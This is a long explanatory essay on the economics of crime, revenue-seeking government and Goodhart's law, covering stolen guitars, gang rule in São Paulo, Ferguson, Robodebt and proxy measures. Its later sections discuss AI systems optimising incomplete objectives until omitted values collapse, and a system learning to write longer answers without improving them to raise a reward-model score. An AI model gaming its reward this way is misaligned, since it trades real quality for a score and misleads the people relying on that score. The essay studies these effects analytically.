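Suppose a thief steals a guitar that its owner would not have sold for less than £1,000. The owner had already spent £200 on locks. The thief keeps the guitar and, after allowing for his tools and time, gains £600.

| Thief's gain | Result for society if the gain counts | Result if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| £600 | Loss of £600 | Loss of £1,200 |
| £1,500 | Gain of £300 | Loss of £1,200 |

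In the first row, the theft is bad on either calculation, and the choice between them affects only how much the town should spend to prevent it. In the second row, the thief is a better musician and gains £1,500. He could pay the owner £1,200 to cover both the guitar and the locks and still be £300 ahead, so the theft passes the Kaldor-Hicks test even though he pays nothing. The same is true in Dworkin's example of a tyrant who hands a book to a keener reader. In the second row, whether the theft is bad at all depends on whether the thief's gain counts.

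George Stigler, Becker's colleague at Chicago, thought that a criminal's gain from crime should not count as a benefit to society. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler 1974, first published in 1970), he asked what evidence there was that society values the pleasure someone gets from murder, rape or arson. He accepted that a crime may benefit others, as when an arsonist's fire warms the neighbouring houses, but thought such benefits too rare and too small to influence policy.

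Stigler suspected that Becker needed to count the offender's gain as a benefit to stop punishments from growing without limit. A one in ten chance of losing £4,000 and a one in a hundred chance of losing £40,000 both cost a burglar £400 on average, but the second needs far fewer police. A government that wanted only cheap deterrence would therefore catch few offenders and impose ruinous fines on them. If some offences do more good than harm, that is a reason for restraint, because very harsh penalties would prevent those offences too. Stigler's own reason was that a thief who will lose his hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000, so lesser crimes need lighter penalties whether or not anyone counts the thief's gain.

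*Should Offenders' Gains Be Counted?* (Miceli, 2021) reviews the debate over its title question. Steven Shavell suggested a compromise in 1985, giving little weight to pleasure in a victim's suffering but counting ordinary benefits such as arriving on time. Lewin and Trumbull wrote in 1990 that calling conduct criminal already expresses a judgement that it has no social value. David Friedman replied in 2000 that economists who first sort people into the deserving and the undeserving will only get back the moral conclusions they put in.

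Friedman's reply is strongest when a legislature is deciding what to forbid. Miceli gives the example of cattle that stray onto a neighbour's crops, where nobody can say who is harming whom until the law gives one party the right to use the land. Nurhan and Short (2026) also note in *Modelling crime response to deterrence* that societies change their minds about which gains are illicit. A formula that ignored lawbreakers' interests would have made every unjust law look better than it was, including the laws that civil rights protesters broke. But there are options between counting every pleasure at full value and counting none. Shavell's compromise requires a moral judgement, and so does Becker's formula, because giving a sadist's pleasure the same weight as a commuter's gain from arriving on time is also a judgement about social welfare.

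### Locks, crowbars and the chance to buy

Some economists used to treat theft as no net loss to society because the thief gains what the victim loses. Gordon Tullock disagreed in *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft*, a 1967 article reprinted as Tullock (2008). Researchers had been finding that monopolies and tariffs did surprisingly little damage, and Tullock argued that they had left out what people spend on winning such privileges and resisting them. His clearest comparison was with theft, where thieves and victims also use up resources trying to obtain or avoid transfers. *The Cost of Transfers* (Tullock, 1971) extended the point to war, bargaining and government redistribution.

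In the first guitar theft, suppose the guitar was worth £1,000 to its owner but only £700 to the thief, who used £100 of tools and time to steal it. Society's loss is £600: £300 because the guitar went to someone who valued it less, £100 for the thief's efforts and £200 for the owner's locks. If the thief had also valued the guitar at £1,000, the theft would only have transferred its value from one person to another, but the £300 of effort and locks would still have been wasted. Owners who are never robbed also buy locks. A thousand households that spend £200 each lose £200,000, which could easily exceed everything that thieves take from them.

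Becker made part of this point in a footnote. If thieves compete, they will keep putting time and equipment into theft until these cost about as much as the loot is worth, so the value of stolen goods roughly measures the social cost of theft. In his Nobel lecture, Becker said he should also have included what potential victims spend to protect themselves.

Tullock's argument helps explain what is wrong with the second theft, in which the musician gains £1,500. That theft passes the test if we consider it alone and after the event. But if the law let people take whatever they valued more than its owner did, owners would buy better locks and hide their guitars, and the money and effort they spent could exceed the benefit of moving a few instruments to better players.

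The musician could have bought the guitar instead. If his £1,500 gain is what remains after £100 of tools and time, the guitar was worth £1,600 to him. At a price of £1,300, he and the owner would each have been £300 better off, a total gain of £600. The theft produces a total gain of only £500, because the musician gains £1,500 and the owner loses £1,000. The theft is therefore more efficient than leaving the guitar with its owner, but less efficient than a sale.

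Richard Posner described such crimes in 1985 as ways of bypassing the market. Curry and Doyle (2016), in *Integrating Market Alternatives into the Economic Theory of Optimal Deterrence*, modelled this idea by letting would-be criminals also trade. As Miceli explains their result, maximising welfare in this model is the same as minimising the cost of crime, even though welfare includes the thief's gain. One can therefore accept Becker's formula and still condemn the theft. The model also helps explain why courts may accept necessity as a partial defence, since a walker who breaks into an empty cabin during a snowstorm has nobody to buy shelter from.

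This reply works well for guitars, but Miceli doubts that it applies to many of Stigler's examples, because nobody can buy the right to commit murder. The reply also assumes that the thief has the money to buy what he steals. A father who steals medicine may benefit far more than the chemist loses, but if he could not have paid for it, his gain will appear small when measured by what people would pay.

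### When one gang does less harm than several

Economists usually object to monopoly because a monopolist sells less, at a higher price, than competing firms would. Buchanan (1972) argued in *Defense of Organized Crime* that people may be better off with this restricted output when the product is heroin or protection from arson. A gang that controls a district also itself suffers harm that rival gangs would inflict on one another. If it robs a shop too often, the shop will close, and if it murders people, the police will come, so it has reasons to do less of both. He added that police can watch a few organised groups more cheaply than many small ones.

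*Pax Monopolista and Crime* (Biderman, De Lima and colleagues, 2014) tests this in São Paulo, where a prison gang called the Primeiro Comando da Capital (PCC) spread through the city's poor neighbourhoods, or favelas, in the 2000s. The study uses the fact that the gang took over different favelas at different times. Violent crime fell where the gang became dominant, but property crime did not change. The results support Buchanan's argument for violent crime but not for property crime.

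Pantaleão (2025), in *Peace Dividends*, made a similar comparison for 2003 to 2013, between favelas the gang had newly entered and those it had not yet reached. The gang's arrival increased the number of formal jobs and registered firms. Satellites also recorded more light at night, which suggests more informal business too. Pantaleão attributes this to the gang's rules. The gang banned unauthorised killings, held hearings to settle disputes and stopped dealers from fighting over territory. It also lived mainly on drug sales and did not systematically extort residents, whereas studies of gangs that live by extortion have found that they make people poorer.

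In 2018, Danilo Freire and, separately, Marcelo Justus and colleagues attributed little or none of the fall in killings to the PCC, and a police prosecutor told Pantaleão that the idea was a conspiracy theory. Pantaleão concedes that better policing may have contributed. He argues that Justus and colleagues measured the gang's strength badly, by counting its attacks in a single month of 2006, and that evidence from individual favelas can separate the gang's effect from that of statewide policies. That seems a good reason to prefer the neighbourhood studies. But they compare favelas under one gang with favelas where gangs still fought, so they cannot show how residents would have fared under a decent police force.

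### Bandits who stay

A gang that keeps order in a district and lives off its trade somewhat resembles an early state. The American economist Mancur Olson made this comparison in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). A roving bandit takes everything he finds, because the next bandit would take whatever he left, so villagers have little reason to produce anything worth stealing. A stationary bandit, who settles down and drives the others away, does better by taking only part of each year's harvest. He then has an interest in next year's harvest and in protecting the people who grow it. Olson's example was the Chinese warlord Feng Yuxiang, who suppressed roving bandits in the 1920s. Most people in his territory much preferred him to the bandits.

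Martin McGuire and Olson developed the argument mathematically in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (1996). They say people have an "encompassing interest" in a society when they receive a large enough share of its income to suffer noticeably from any damage they do to it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a country's output is 100(1 − *t*) at a tax rate of *t*, because people work less as taxes rise.

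| Who sets the tax | Tax rate | Output | Tax collected | Income left after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roving bandits, who take everything | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A ruler who lives on tax alone | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Rulers who also earn a third of after-tax income | 25% | 75 | 18.75 | 56.25 |
| Nobody | 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The ruler who lives on tax alone collects 100*t*(1 − *t*) at a tax rate of *t*, which is largest when *t* is 0.5. He knows that this rate halves the country's output. But if he lowered it slightly, he would lose as much from the lower rate as he gained from the extra output, so he has no reason to change it.

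Suppose that a governing majority keeps the tax for itself and also earns a third of what is left. It receives 100*t*(1 − *t*) from tax and a third of 100(1 − *t*)² from work. The total is largest, at 37.5, when *t* is 0.25. At a rate of 50 percent the majority would receive only 33.3, because it would lose more in earnings than it gained in tax. It chooses the lower rate entirely out of self-interest, but everyone else also benefits, keeping 37.5 instead of 16.7. If the majority's share of earnings rose to a half, its best rate would be zero.

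The last row of the illustration does not describe an ideal, because the illustration leaves out public goods such as roads, courts and defence. Taxes pay for these goods, and output would collapse without them. McGuire and Olson's model includes them, and even a selfish autocrat pays for some because they increase what he can tax. But if he takes half of all output, he will only spend money on a road if it adds at least £2 to output for each pound spent, though his subjects would want every road that added more than £1.

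A ruler also needs to expect to stay in power. One who expects a rival to overthrow him next year has little interest in later harvests, and Olson thought such a ruler would seize whatever he could, much as a roving bandit does.

The ruler's tax wastes so much that both he and his subjects could gain if they paid him to abolish it, but such bargains tend to fail. In the illustration, he collects 25 and leaves his subjects 25. If he abolished the tax in return for a fixed payment of 40, output would rise to 100 and they would keep 60. Daron Acemoglu explained the problem in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003). As long as the ruler has an army, he can accept the 40 and then tax people anyway, and once he has given up the army, they can stop paying him.

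Some rulers may not be willing to give up power for money. Robin Hanson had defended efficient policies on the grounds that everyone gains from them in the long run. On the blog Econlib (2009), the economist Bryan Caplan objected that Kim Jong-Il, then dictator of North Korea, held the power of life and death over a nation, and that billions in compensation could not have bought him that. Hanson replied that one should ask whether Kim would have accepted a general rule of efficient policy at fifteen, before he could be confident of his future. This test may be a good way to judge whether a rule is fair, but it would not have given the adult Kim a reason to step down.

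### Scientific forestry

The political scientist James Scott opens *Seeing Like a State* (1998) with rulers who pursued forest revenue so narrowly that they eventually reduced it. In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony feared wood shortages and wanted a steady income from the state's forests, so they surveyed the land, sorted trees by size and calculated how much timber a standard tree would yield. Over the following decades, foresters replaced mixed woodland with straight rows of Norway spruce, all the same age, which were easy to count and fell.

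Villagers had used the old forests for grazing, firewood, food and medicines. These uses brought the treasury little money, so it largely ignored them in its calculations. When new plantations replaced the old forests, the treasury got what it wanted, but villagers lost many of these uses.

The first generation of spruce grew very well, partly because it fed on soil the mixed forest had built up. The second generation did worse, and storms and insects did more damage to trees of one species and age. Scott cites a German forester's estimate that two or three generations of pure spruce reduced production by 20 to 30 percent. Foresters later put up nesting boxes for birds and reared ant colonies to replace some of what their predecessors had removed.

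By then the timber tables had failed as a measure even of future timber, but the wrong measure is only part of the explanation. The decline took most of a century to appear, and at an interest rate of 4 percent, a hundred thalers due in eighty years are worth only about four today. A treasury that had foreseen the damage might still have planted spruce, because it would have enjoyed the revenue and left the poor soil to its successors. Scott uses the forest partly as a metaphor for state planning in general, and Germans did need the timber. Better tables would have helped the foresters, but they would have helped villagers or later generations only if someone in government had cared about those people.

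### Policing for revenue

Becker preferred fines to prison because fines cost society almost nothing. But a town that keeps the fines will count them as income. In Becker's formula, the best enforcement of speed limits minimises the total cost of accidents and policing, whereas a town treasurer does best if drivers keep speeding and paying fines.

Stigler warned that agencies with their own aims, not "society", enforce the laws. He complained that agencies often pursued many easy cases to improve their record instead of going after people who did a lot of damage. The US Secret Service reported that the public lost $1,658,100.75 to counterfeit money in 1967, and Stigler guessed that the agency spent about half of its $17 million budget on preventing counterfeiting. This spending was not necessarily too high, since there might have been far more counterfeiting without it. He wanted the agency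 to ask whether one more dollar of enforcement would prevent a dollar of loss, which its annual report could not show.

Later researchers tested whether money influences policing. Thomas Garrett and Gary Wagner, in *Red Ink in the Rearview Mirror* (2009), compared traffic tickets with local government revenue in North Carolina counties from 1990 to 2003. Police issued significantly more tickets in the year after a county's revenue fell, but did not issue fewer after it rose. A 10 percent fall in revenue was associated with about 6.4 percent faster growth in tickets. This one-sided pattern is hard to explain by changes in how people drive, although recessions may cause some.

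Forfeiture laws let the authorities seize property they connect to a crime. They provide another test because American states differ in how much of the proceeds local police may keep. *To Serve and Collect* (2019), by Michael Makowsky, Thomas Stratmann and Alex Tabarrok, uses these differences. Where officials could easily keep the money, local budget deficits led to more seizures of property and more arrests of black and Hispanic people for drug offences and drunk driving. Deficits had no such effect on arrests of white people for the same offences. This design is more convincing than a comparison of poor and rich towns because it tests whether a deficit has a different effect where police can profit from seizures.

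Collecting money also takes time that the police could spend on other work. Rebecca Goldstein, Michael Sances and Hye Young You found in *Exploitative Revenues, Law Enforcement, and the Quality of Government Service* (2020) that cities which relied more on fines, fees and forfeitures solved a smaller share of crimes. When a city raised one percentage point more of its revenue this way, the share solved was about 6 percentage points lower for violent crimes and 8 points lower for property crimes. The result held when they used commuting times to predict which cities would collect more in fines, though long commutes might also affect police work in other ways.

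Ferguson, Missouri, became the best-known case after a police officer killed Michael Brown there in 2014. The US Department of Justice reported in 2015 that city officials had urged the police chief and the municipal court to bring in more money. Fines and fees supplied $1.38 million of the city's $11.07 million general revenue in 2010, and the city budgeted for them to supply $3.09 million of $13.26 million in 2015. Black people made up about two-thirds of residents but received 90 percent of the citations. Hylton cites the department's finding that these practices violated civil rights law, and would allow fines to pay for law enforcement only under strict conditions.

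### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated method, known as Robodebt, to claim money back from people who had received welfare. A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported on it in July 2023.

Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office could supply only annual totals. The system divided a person's annual income by 26 and compared the result with what they had reported. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the second half, when she truthfully reported earning nothing. Her average income was A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appeared to have hidden that amount in every fortnight on benefits. She then had to prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips from several years earlier. Officials had previously investigated such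 mismatches themselves, often by contacting employers, and the scheme was expected to save money largely because it removed that work.

Government lawyers advised in 2014 that using averages in this way would require a change in the law. The Commission found that the proposal sent to cabinet the following year did not mention this. Tribunal members later ruled against some of the debts, but the department did not appeal, and so avoided a public ruling that would have applied to everyone. The averaging stopped in November 2019, when the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court. In 2021 Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

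Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Her Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts. It also reported that the scheme had saved about A$406 million and cost about A$971 million to run and dismantle.

Robodebt eventually failed by the government's own measure. An annual average was a bad guide to fortnightly income, and the forecast savings included debts that people did not owe. Welfare recipients complained from the start that the debts were wrong, but many paid because they could not find the records or afford to fight. The scheme lasted four years partly because the errors helped the budget as long as people paid, and a more accurate calculation would have reduced the savings that officials had promised.

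### When do private and social optima coincide?

People who pursue their own advantage also serve others if they have to bear the costs they impose. A musician who must pay the owner's price will take the guitar only if it is worth more to him than to her. In the 1950s, Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu showed that self-interested trade leads to a Pareto-efficient outcome if nobody can control prices, everything people care about has a price, and buyers know what they are getting. The council's deal with the ambulance contractor did not meet the last condition.

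Competition is useful only if the other conditions hold. Competing bakers have to offer better or cheaper bread because customers can refuse to buy from them. Villagers cannot refuse a bandit, so competition between bandits strips the village faster, and competition between gangs may increase murders. Buchanan's criminal monopoly is another case of Lipsey and Lancaster's result.

When an action harms people who have not agreed to it, a government can try to charge for the harm. Becker showed that if every offender were caught, the best fine would equal the harm from one more offence plus the cost of catching the person who commits it. If the police catch only one offender in four, the fine has to be about four times as large. A polluter who faces such a charge will keep polluting only when the benefit exceeds the damage. Someone has to measure that damage, and Stigler's objection still applies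 to crimes such as rape, which people want to forbid, not price. It also matters who receives the money. After the events in Ferguson, the state of Missouri lowered the cap on traffic fines from 30 to 20 percent of a town's revenue, which reduced the reward for writing tickets without abolishing the fines.

A ruler's interests come closer to everyone's when he shares in the country's income and when the people he harms can remove him or take him to court. Neither was true of Ferguson's officials to any great extent. Few residents voted in city elections, and in 2014 the mayor and five of the six council members were white. In Australia, people with little political influence complained for years before a court case stopped the averaging. A company that deploys an AI system may be in a similar position if the people it affects are not its customers.

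Elections alone may not protect a minority. In the tax illustration, the majority chose a rate of 25 percent because it had to pay the same rate on its own earnings. If it could tax only other people, whose earnings it does not share, it would charge them 50 percent, as the ruler who lives on tax alone does. A rule that everyone pays the same rate would protect those people more than the right to vote, because the majority can always outvote them.

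## Why does a measure part from its purpose when it is maximised?

The council in the ambulance town could not count what it wanted, as a thief or a tax collector usually can, so it tracked response times instead, which was sensible for a while. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists have found several reasons why a measure can track a purpose well in ordinary use but stop tracking it when someone maximises it. Their mathematics takes the purpose as given, so it explains how people end up with the wrong measure, but not why a measure might benefit the wrong people.

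### Ten hours and two tasks

Suppose the ambulance crew has ten hours a week to prepare for its calls. It spends *a* hours on speed, learning routes and keeping the vehicle ready, and *b* hours practising treatment, so *a* + *b* = 10. The council records only *a*. Both kinds of preparation help patients, but the first hour of either helps more than the tenth, so a simple formula for the true value of the week's preparation is √*a* + √*b*.

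| Hours on speed (measured) | Hours practising treatment | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 7 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The measured number rises throughout the table. True value also rises up to 5 hours, so a council that checked its target at that point would find it working. Beyond 5 hours, each extra hour spent on speed adds less value than the lost hour of practice takes away. At 9 hours patients are no better off than at 1 hour, and at 10 hours they are worse off.

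The measure fails, even though the record is accurate, because both tasks take time from the same ten hours, each has diminishing returns, and the council sees only one of the tasks.

Now suppose the council pays for what it measures. If a crew earns a fixed wage and doesn't mind how it divides its time, it will split its ten hours evenly when the council asks, which gives a value of 4.47. With even a tiny bonus for each hour spent on speed, the crew earns most by spending all ten hours on speed, and the value falls to 3.16. The bonus might also persuade the crew to work longer, but if all its time goes to speed, it would have to work 20 hours to bring the value back to 4.47.

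Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, used this kind of reasoning to explain why so many contracts contain no performance pay. Earlier theory held that employers limit performance pay because workers dislike risky incomes, but this could not explain why it is often absent altogether. Homeowners, for example, rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and commercial clients often offer one. Their explanation is that a commercial client can specify and check the quality of the work, whereas a homeowner has no good way to measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice.

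They proved that if the job is worthless without these unmeasured qualities, the homeowner's best contract pays a fixed wage, even when the builder doesn't mind risk. They assumed that the builder would do some work without a bonus and would find every task equally tiring, so any bonus for speed would draw all his attention to speed.

That all-or-nothing switch comes from the assumption that the builder is indifferent between tasks. A crew that also cares about patients will move only some of its hours to speed. If it maximises the true value of its preparation plus a bonus of 0.1 per hour of speed, it spends about 7 hours on speed, and true value falls only from 4.47 to 4.38. The effect also depends on whether the tasks compete. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer should pay more for the measured task when doing it makes the unmeasured one easier. This might happen if teaching basic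 skills also made it easier to teach pupils to think.

They cite some evidence from electronics companies, which sell partly through their own staff and partly through independent agents on commission. Studies by Anderson, and by Anderson and Schmittlein, found that companies tended to use their own staff where it was hard to measure what each person had sold. This is what the model predicts, because commission is most dangerous where sales figures leave out much of the job.

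### How distorted is a measure?

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures by two properties. A measure is distorted to the extent that the actions that raise it differ from those that raise true value. It is risky to the extent that it changes for reasons outside the worker's control.

Distortion can be pictured as the angle between two arrows, one for true value and one for the council's measure. If an hour on speed and an hour of practice each add one unit of true value, the first arrow points equally towards both tasks. The second points only towards speed, 45 degrees away. In a standard version of the model, where workers do nothing extra without a bonus and effort becomes steadily more tiring, the best bonus achieves a share of the possible benefit equal to the squared cosine of this angle, which here is half. If the council finds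 a measure that also gives half credit for practice, the angle shrinks to about 18 degrees and the share rises to 90 percent. Even a rough measure of the neglected task can therefore recover much of the lost benefit.

The council could remove nearly all the distortion by paying the crew according to how many patients survive. But in a small town, a few more heart attacks than usual would change that figure more than anything the crew did, and the crew would want a higher wage for taking on that risk. The council therefore has to balance reducing the distortion against putting more risk on the crew.

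### Objectives that leave something out

The ambulance example has only two tasks, and the damage is limited because the crew cannot practise for less than zero hours. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a more general result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world and gives a machine an objective that includes only some of them. More of any feature makes the person better off but uses up a shared resource. The machine improves the features in its objective as far as the resource allows.

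If the machine ever settles on a final state, every feature missing from the list will be at its lowest possible level. If a missing feature were above that level, the machine could raise its score by reducing that feature and putting the freed resources into a listed one, so it would not have settled. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this is not necessarily bad, because the lowest possible level may be tolerable.

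Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the result is bad. First, moving far enough in any direction must make the world either impossible or undesirable. (Technically, for any level of utility, the feasible states that give the person at least that much must form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded.) Second, at least one missing feature must be able to fall low enough. Under these conditions, complete optimisation will leave the person below any chosen level of utility, however low, regardless of which features are on the list or how the machine searches.

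Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. Overall value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, so the highest possible total is 20, with 5 of each. If the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement quality, it ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, a total of 14.1. If the feed starts with high diversity and wellbeing, overall value first rises and then falls below its starting level. The same happens whichever two features the designers choose.

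The first condition holds in many cases where each feature brings diminishing returns, as in the ambulance example. The second is more demanding. Some things have a floor that people can live with, but others, such as trust in a company or the number of fish in a lake, can fall a long way before anyone is forced to stop. The theorem also applies to a machine that optimises completely. Before it reaches that point, the machine may find improvements that make nothing else worse, as the council did when it paid for a second ambulance crew and shortened every wait. Once those run out, every further gain has to make something else worse.

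### Picking the highest score

So far the measure has been accurate but incomplete. Many measures also contain error, so picking the highest score means picking partly for error. Let *G* be the true quality of an applicant for a paramedic's job, *ξ* the error in a test, and *M* = *G* + *ξ* the score. Suppose *G* and *ξ* are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one.

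An applicant who scores 3 then has an expected quality of 1.5. Quality and error have the same distribution and add up to 3, so each is expected to make up half of the score. In general, the expected value of the goal is half the measure. An applicant who scores 6 has an expected quality of 3, so expected quality still rises with the score, but the expected gap between the two also grows.

An employer can correct for this disappointment by discounting the scores, so *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, treats this as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat. If every score contains the same amount of error, the discount leaves the ranking unchanged and the top scorer is still the best choice. But the discount can change the ranking when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose a second applicant scores 2.4 on a longer test whose error has a quarter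 of the variance. Her expected quality is 2.4 ÷ 1.25 = 1.92, so she is a better choice than the applicant who scored 3.

### When errors are rare but large

The one-half rule depends on the normal distribution, in which very large errors almost never happen. Suppose 10,000 people apply, with quality spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test records quality exactly, except that a clerical error adds 2 points to the scores of ten applicants chosen at random. The score still looks excellent, with a correlation with quality of about 0.98 (1 would be perfect).

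| Whom the employer hires | Average quality |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.50 |
| Top 50 percent | 0.75 |
| Top 10 percent | 0.95 |
| Top 3 percent | 0.97 |
| Top 1 percent | 0.95 |
| Top 0.1 percent | 0.50 |

Being more selective helps the employer until it hires only about 3 percent of applicants. If it hires a smaller share than that, applicants who were ranked highly by mistake make up a growing proportion of those hired, and they fill all of the top ten places.

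El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied how the effect of maximising a measure depends on the tail of the distribution of its error, the gap between the measure and the goal. The tail describes how quickly larger errors become rarer. They call Goodhart's law weak when raising the measure further stops helping the goal, and strong when it harms the goal, so that among the top scores, higher ones go with worse results on the goal.

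The tail matters because it affects how far an applicant who clears a very high pass mark is likely to have overshot it. If one such applicant has a quality of 1 and another has a quality of 0, the weaker one needed an error one point larger to reach the mark.

Suppose two applicants both score above a cutoff, and the weaker one needed a larger error in their favour to reach it. If errors are normally distributed, the weaker applicant is expected to exceed the cutoff by less, so the better applicant still tends to score higher. If errors follow an exponential distribution, which has a heavier tail, both applicants are expected to exceed the cutoff by the same amount, and above a certain score the measure gives no further information about quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that the expected value of the goal then levels off, which is the weak form of Goodhart's law.

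A power-law error has an even heavier tail, and the overshoot grows with the error needed. In one such case, the overshoot averages a third of that error. If the pass mark is 10, the better applicant needs an error of at least 9 and overshoots by 3 on average, while the weaker one needs at least 10 and overshoots by 3⅓. The highest scores therefore tend to belong to weaker applicants, which is the strong form. As the pass mark rises, average quality goes up, then falls sharply, and ends where it would be with no selection, much as in the table.

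A high correlation gives little protection if large errors like these are possible. As a rough guide, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selecting more narrowly than the top half may be counterproductive with a correlation of 0.9, and more narrowly than the top 14 percent with 0.99. Selecting the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The guide is cautious, since an employer following it in the table's example would stop at about the top 22 percent. It also does not apply to normally distributed errors. With such errors and a correlation of 0.9, the expected goal is 81 percent of the measure, however high the measure goes.

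The tail of the goal's distribution matters as well. If a few applicants are enormously better than the rest, and errors of that size are much rarer, an enormous score probably reflects real ability. El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed that the measure then becomes more reliable at the highest scores.

### When the error depends on the goal

In all these cases the error had nothing to do with quality, so a better applicant is always at least as likely as a worse one to clear any given pass mark. The people who clear it therefore cannot be worse, on average, than applicants as a whole. At worst, the employer wastes the effort of testing and does no better than a lottery.

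That protection disappears if large errors mostly raise the scores of bad applicants. If the ten extra-high scores went to cheats who had studied least, the employer who hired the top ten would get some of the worst people available. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed an extreme case in which the error averages zero at every level of quality, but extreme errors are most likely where quality is lowest. In that case, expected quality falls without limit as the measure rises.

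Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analysed dependence between goal and error in two settings. When both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, dependence changes how fast the goal rises but not whether it rises. The correlation between measure and goal among the top scores still shrinks towards zero, because those scores are so close together, but the goal keeps improving. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign. The new category is useful because El-Mhamdi and Hoang had counted a vanishing correlation as the weak form even when the goal kept rising.

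In the other setting, large errors are common and tend to occur where the goal value is low, so the expected goal value falls towards its minimum as the measure rises. It falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. In one version, selecting cases that score above 10 leaves an expected goal value of about one hundredth, and a lighter tail reduces this to about one thousandth. This happens because a lighter tail makes huge errors less likely except where the goal value is very low, so a case with a huge error almost certainly has a very low goal value. Judging the danger therefore requires knowing which cases get the large errors, as well as how heavy the tail is.

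The two papers use "strong" differently. Majka and El-Mhamdi use it to mean that the goal falls to its minimum. The power-law example above is weak by that definition, because quality returns only to the average.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated 100,000 simple recommendation algorithms for a user whose tastes drift towards what he has already seen. The measure used to choose between the algorithms underestimated this drift. It correlated fairly well with the user's real satisfaction (0.8), but the algorithm that scored highest gave him a satisfaction of only 986, when the best available would have given 56,539. They present this as suggestive rather than compelling evidence about real systems.

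### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant sorted the failures known as Goodhart's law into four variants, according to what breaks the link between measure and goal.

| Variant | What breaks the link | A case |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing a high score also chooses a large error | A coach picks basketball players by height alone and misses better, shorter ones |
| Extremal | The measure reaches a range where the old relationship no longer holds | A wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for |
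| Causal | Someone changes the measure by a route that does not pass through the goal | A teacher raises pupils' marks without teaching them anything |
| Adversarial | People with other aims respond to the measure | Residents of Hanoi breed rats for the bounty on tails |

The basketball example comes from *Embedded Agency*, and the wind gauge and teacher examples come from Manheim and Garrabrant. The causal variant also has a less obvious form, in which the measure and the goal are correlated only because they share a cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of informativeness, which tends to make answers both longer and better. A system can therefore learn to write longer answers without improving them.

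The variants often occur together. When the ambulance crew spends more than 5 hours on speed, the measure enters a range where raising it further does harm, so the failure is extremal. If the crew does this to earn the bonus, the failure is also adversarial.

These four kinds of failure call for different precautions. Discounting a score corrects for regressional error but does not stop a teacher from altering marks. *Embedded Agency* points out that an extremal failure is harder to foresee, because it occurs outside the ordinary range from which all the data come. One can guard against a causal failure by deliberately raising the measure in a few places and checking whether the goal improves too. That trial may not reveal an adversarial failure, since people have little reason to game a measure before anything depends on it.

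### A proxy need not fail

None of these results shows that every proxy fails. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, warns that a proxy's correlation with a goal in ordinary conditions does not establish that maximising the proxy will maximise the goal. It also says that the same mechanisms do not make every proxy harmful, and that more optimisation does not necessarily hurt. The outcome depends on the measure, the available choices and the setting.

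In the ambulance example, a council that began at 1 hour of speed would be right to push for more until it reached 5. The employer got almost all of the possible benefit by hiring from the top 3 percent. Even Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, whose theorem is the most pessimistic of these results, proved that a well-chosen incomplete objective brings real improvement near the starting point, provided the machine does not waste resources.

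Some proxies remain useful even when people care about nothing else. Braganza (2019), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, describes the relation between proxy and goal as an angle, much as Baker does. Working only for the proxy still does some good if the angle is less than 90 degrees, but does harm if it is greater.

Braganza simulated people who compete on a proxy, some of whom drop out after losing and are replaced by newcomers who copy the winners' methods. Practices that served the proxy therefore spread, but they levelled off at a point that depended on how much the proxy revealed about the goal and how much people valued doing their jobs well for its own sake. People tried hardest when competition was moderate, rather than very mild or very intense. These results depend heavily on the motives Braganza built into the simulation, but they show that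 the corruption of a measure can be lasting without being total.

### What the remedies cost

A council that cannot measure practice can reduce or drop its bonus for speed. This protects practice, but the council gives up any extra effort the bonus would have brought, and a lazy crew earns as much as a keen one. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest keeping some of that effort by giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with a large bonus, and the rest to another on a fixed wage. For example, one person could maintain the ambulance for a bonus while another runs the training. But many tasks cannot be divided this way, because the same person has to do both the measured and the unmeasured part, as when treating a patient quickly and with care.

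Strong incentives can also work if the worker owns the asset whose value the measure leaves out. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that fast-food franchisees keep at least 90 percent of their restaurant's sales revenue, whereas managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no bonus. A franchisee will suffer if his restaurant loses its reputation, so he has a reason to protect it. He also bears the risk of a bad year, unlike a salaried manager.

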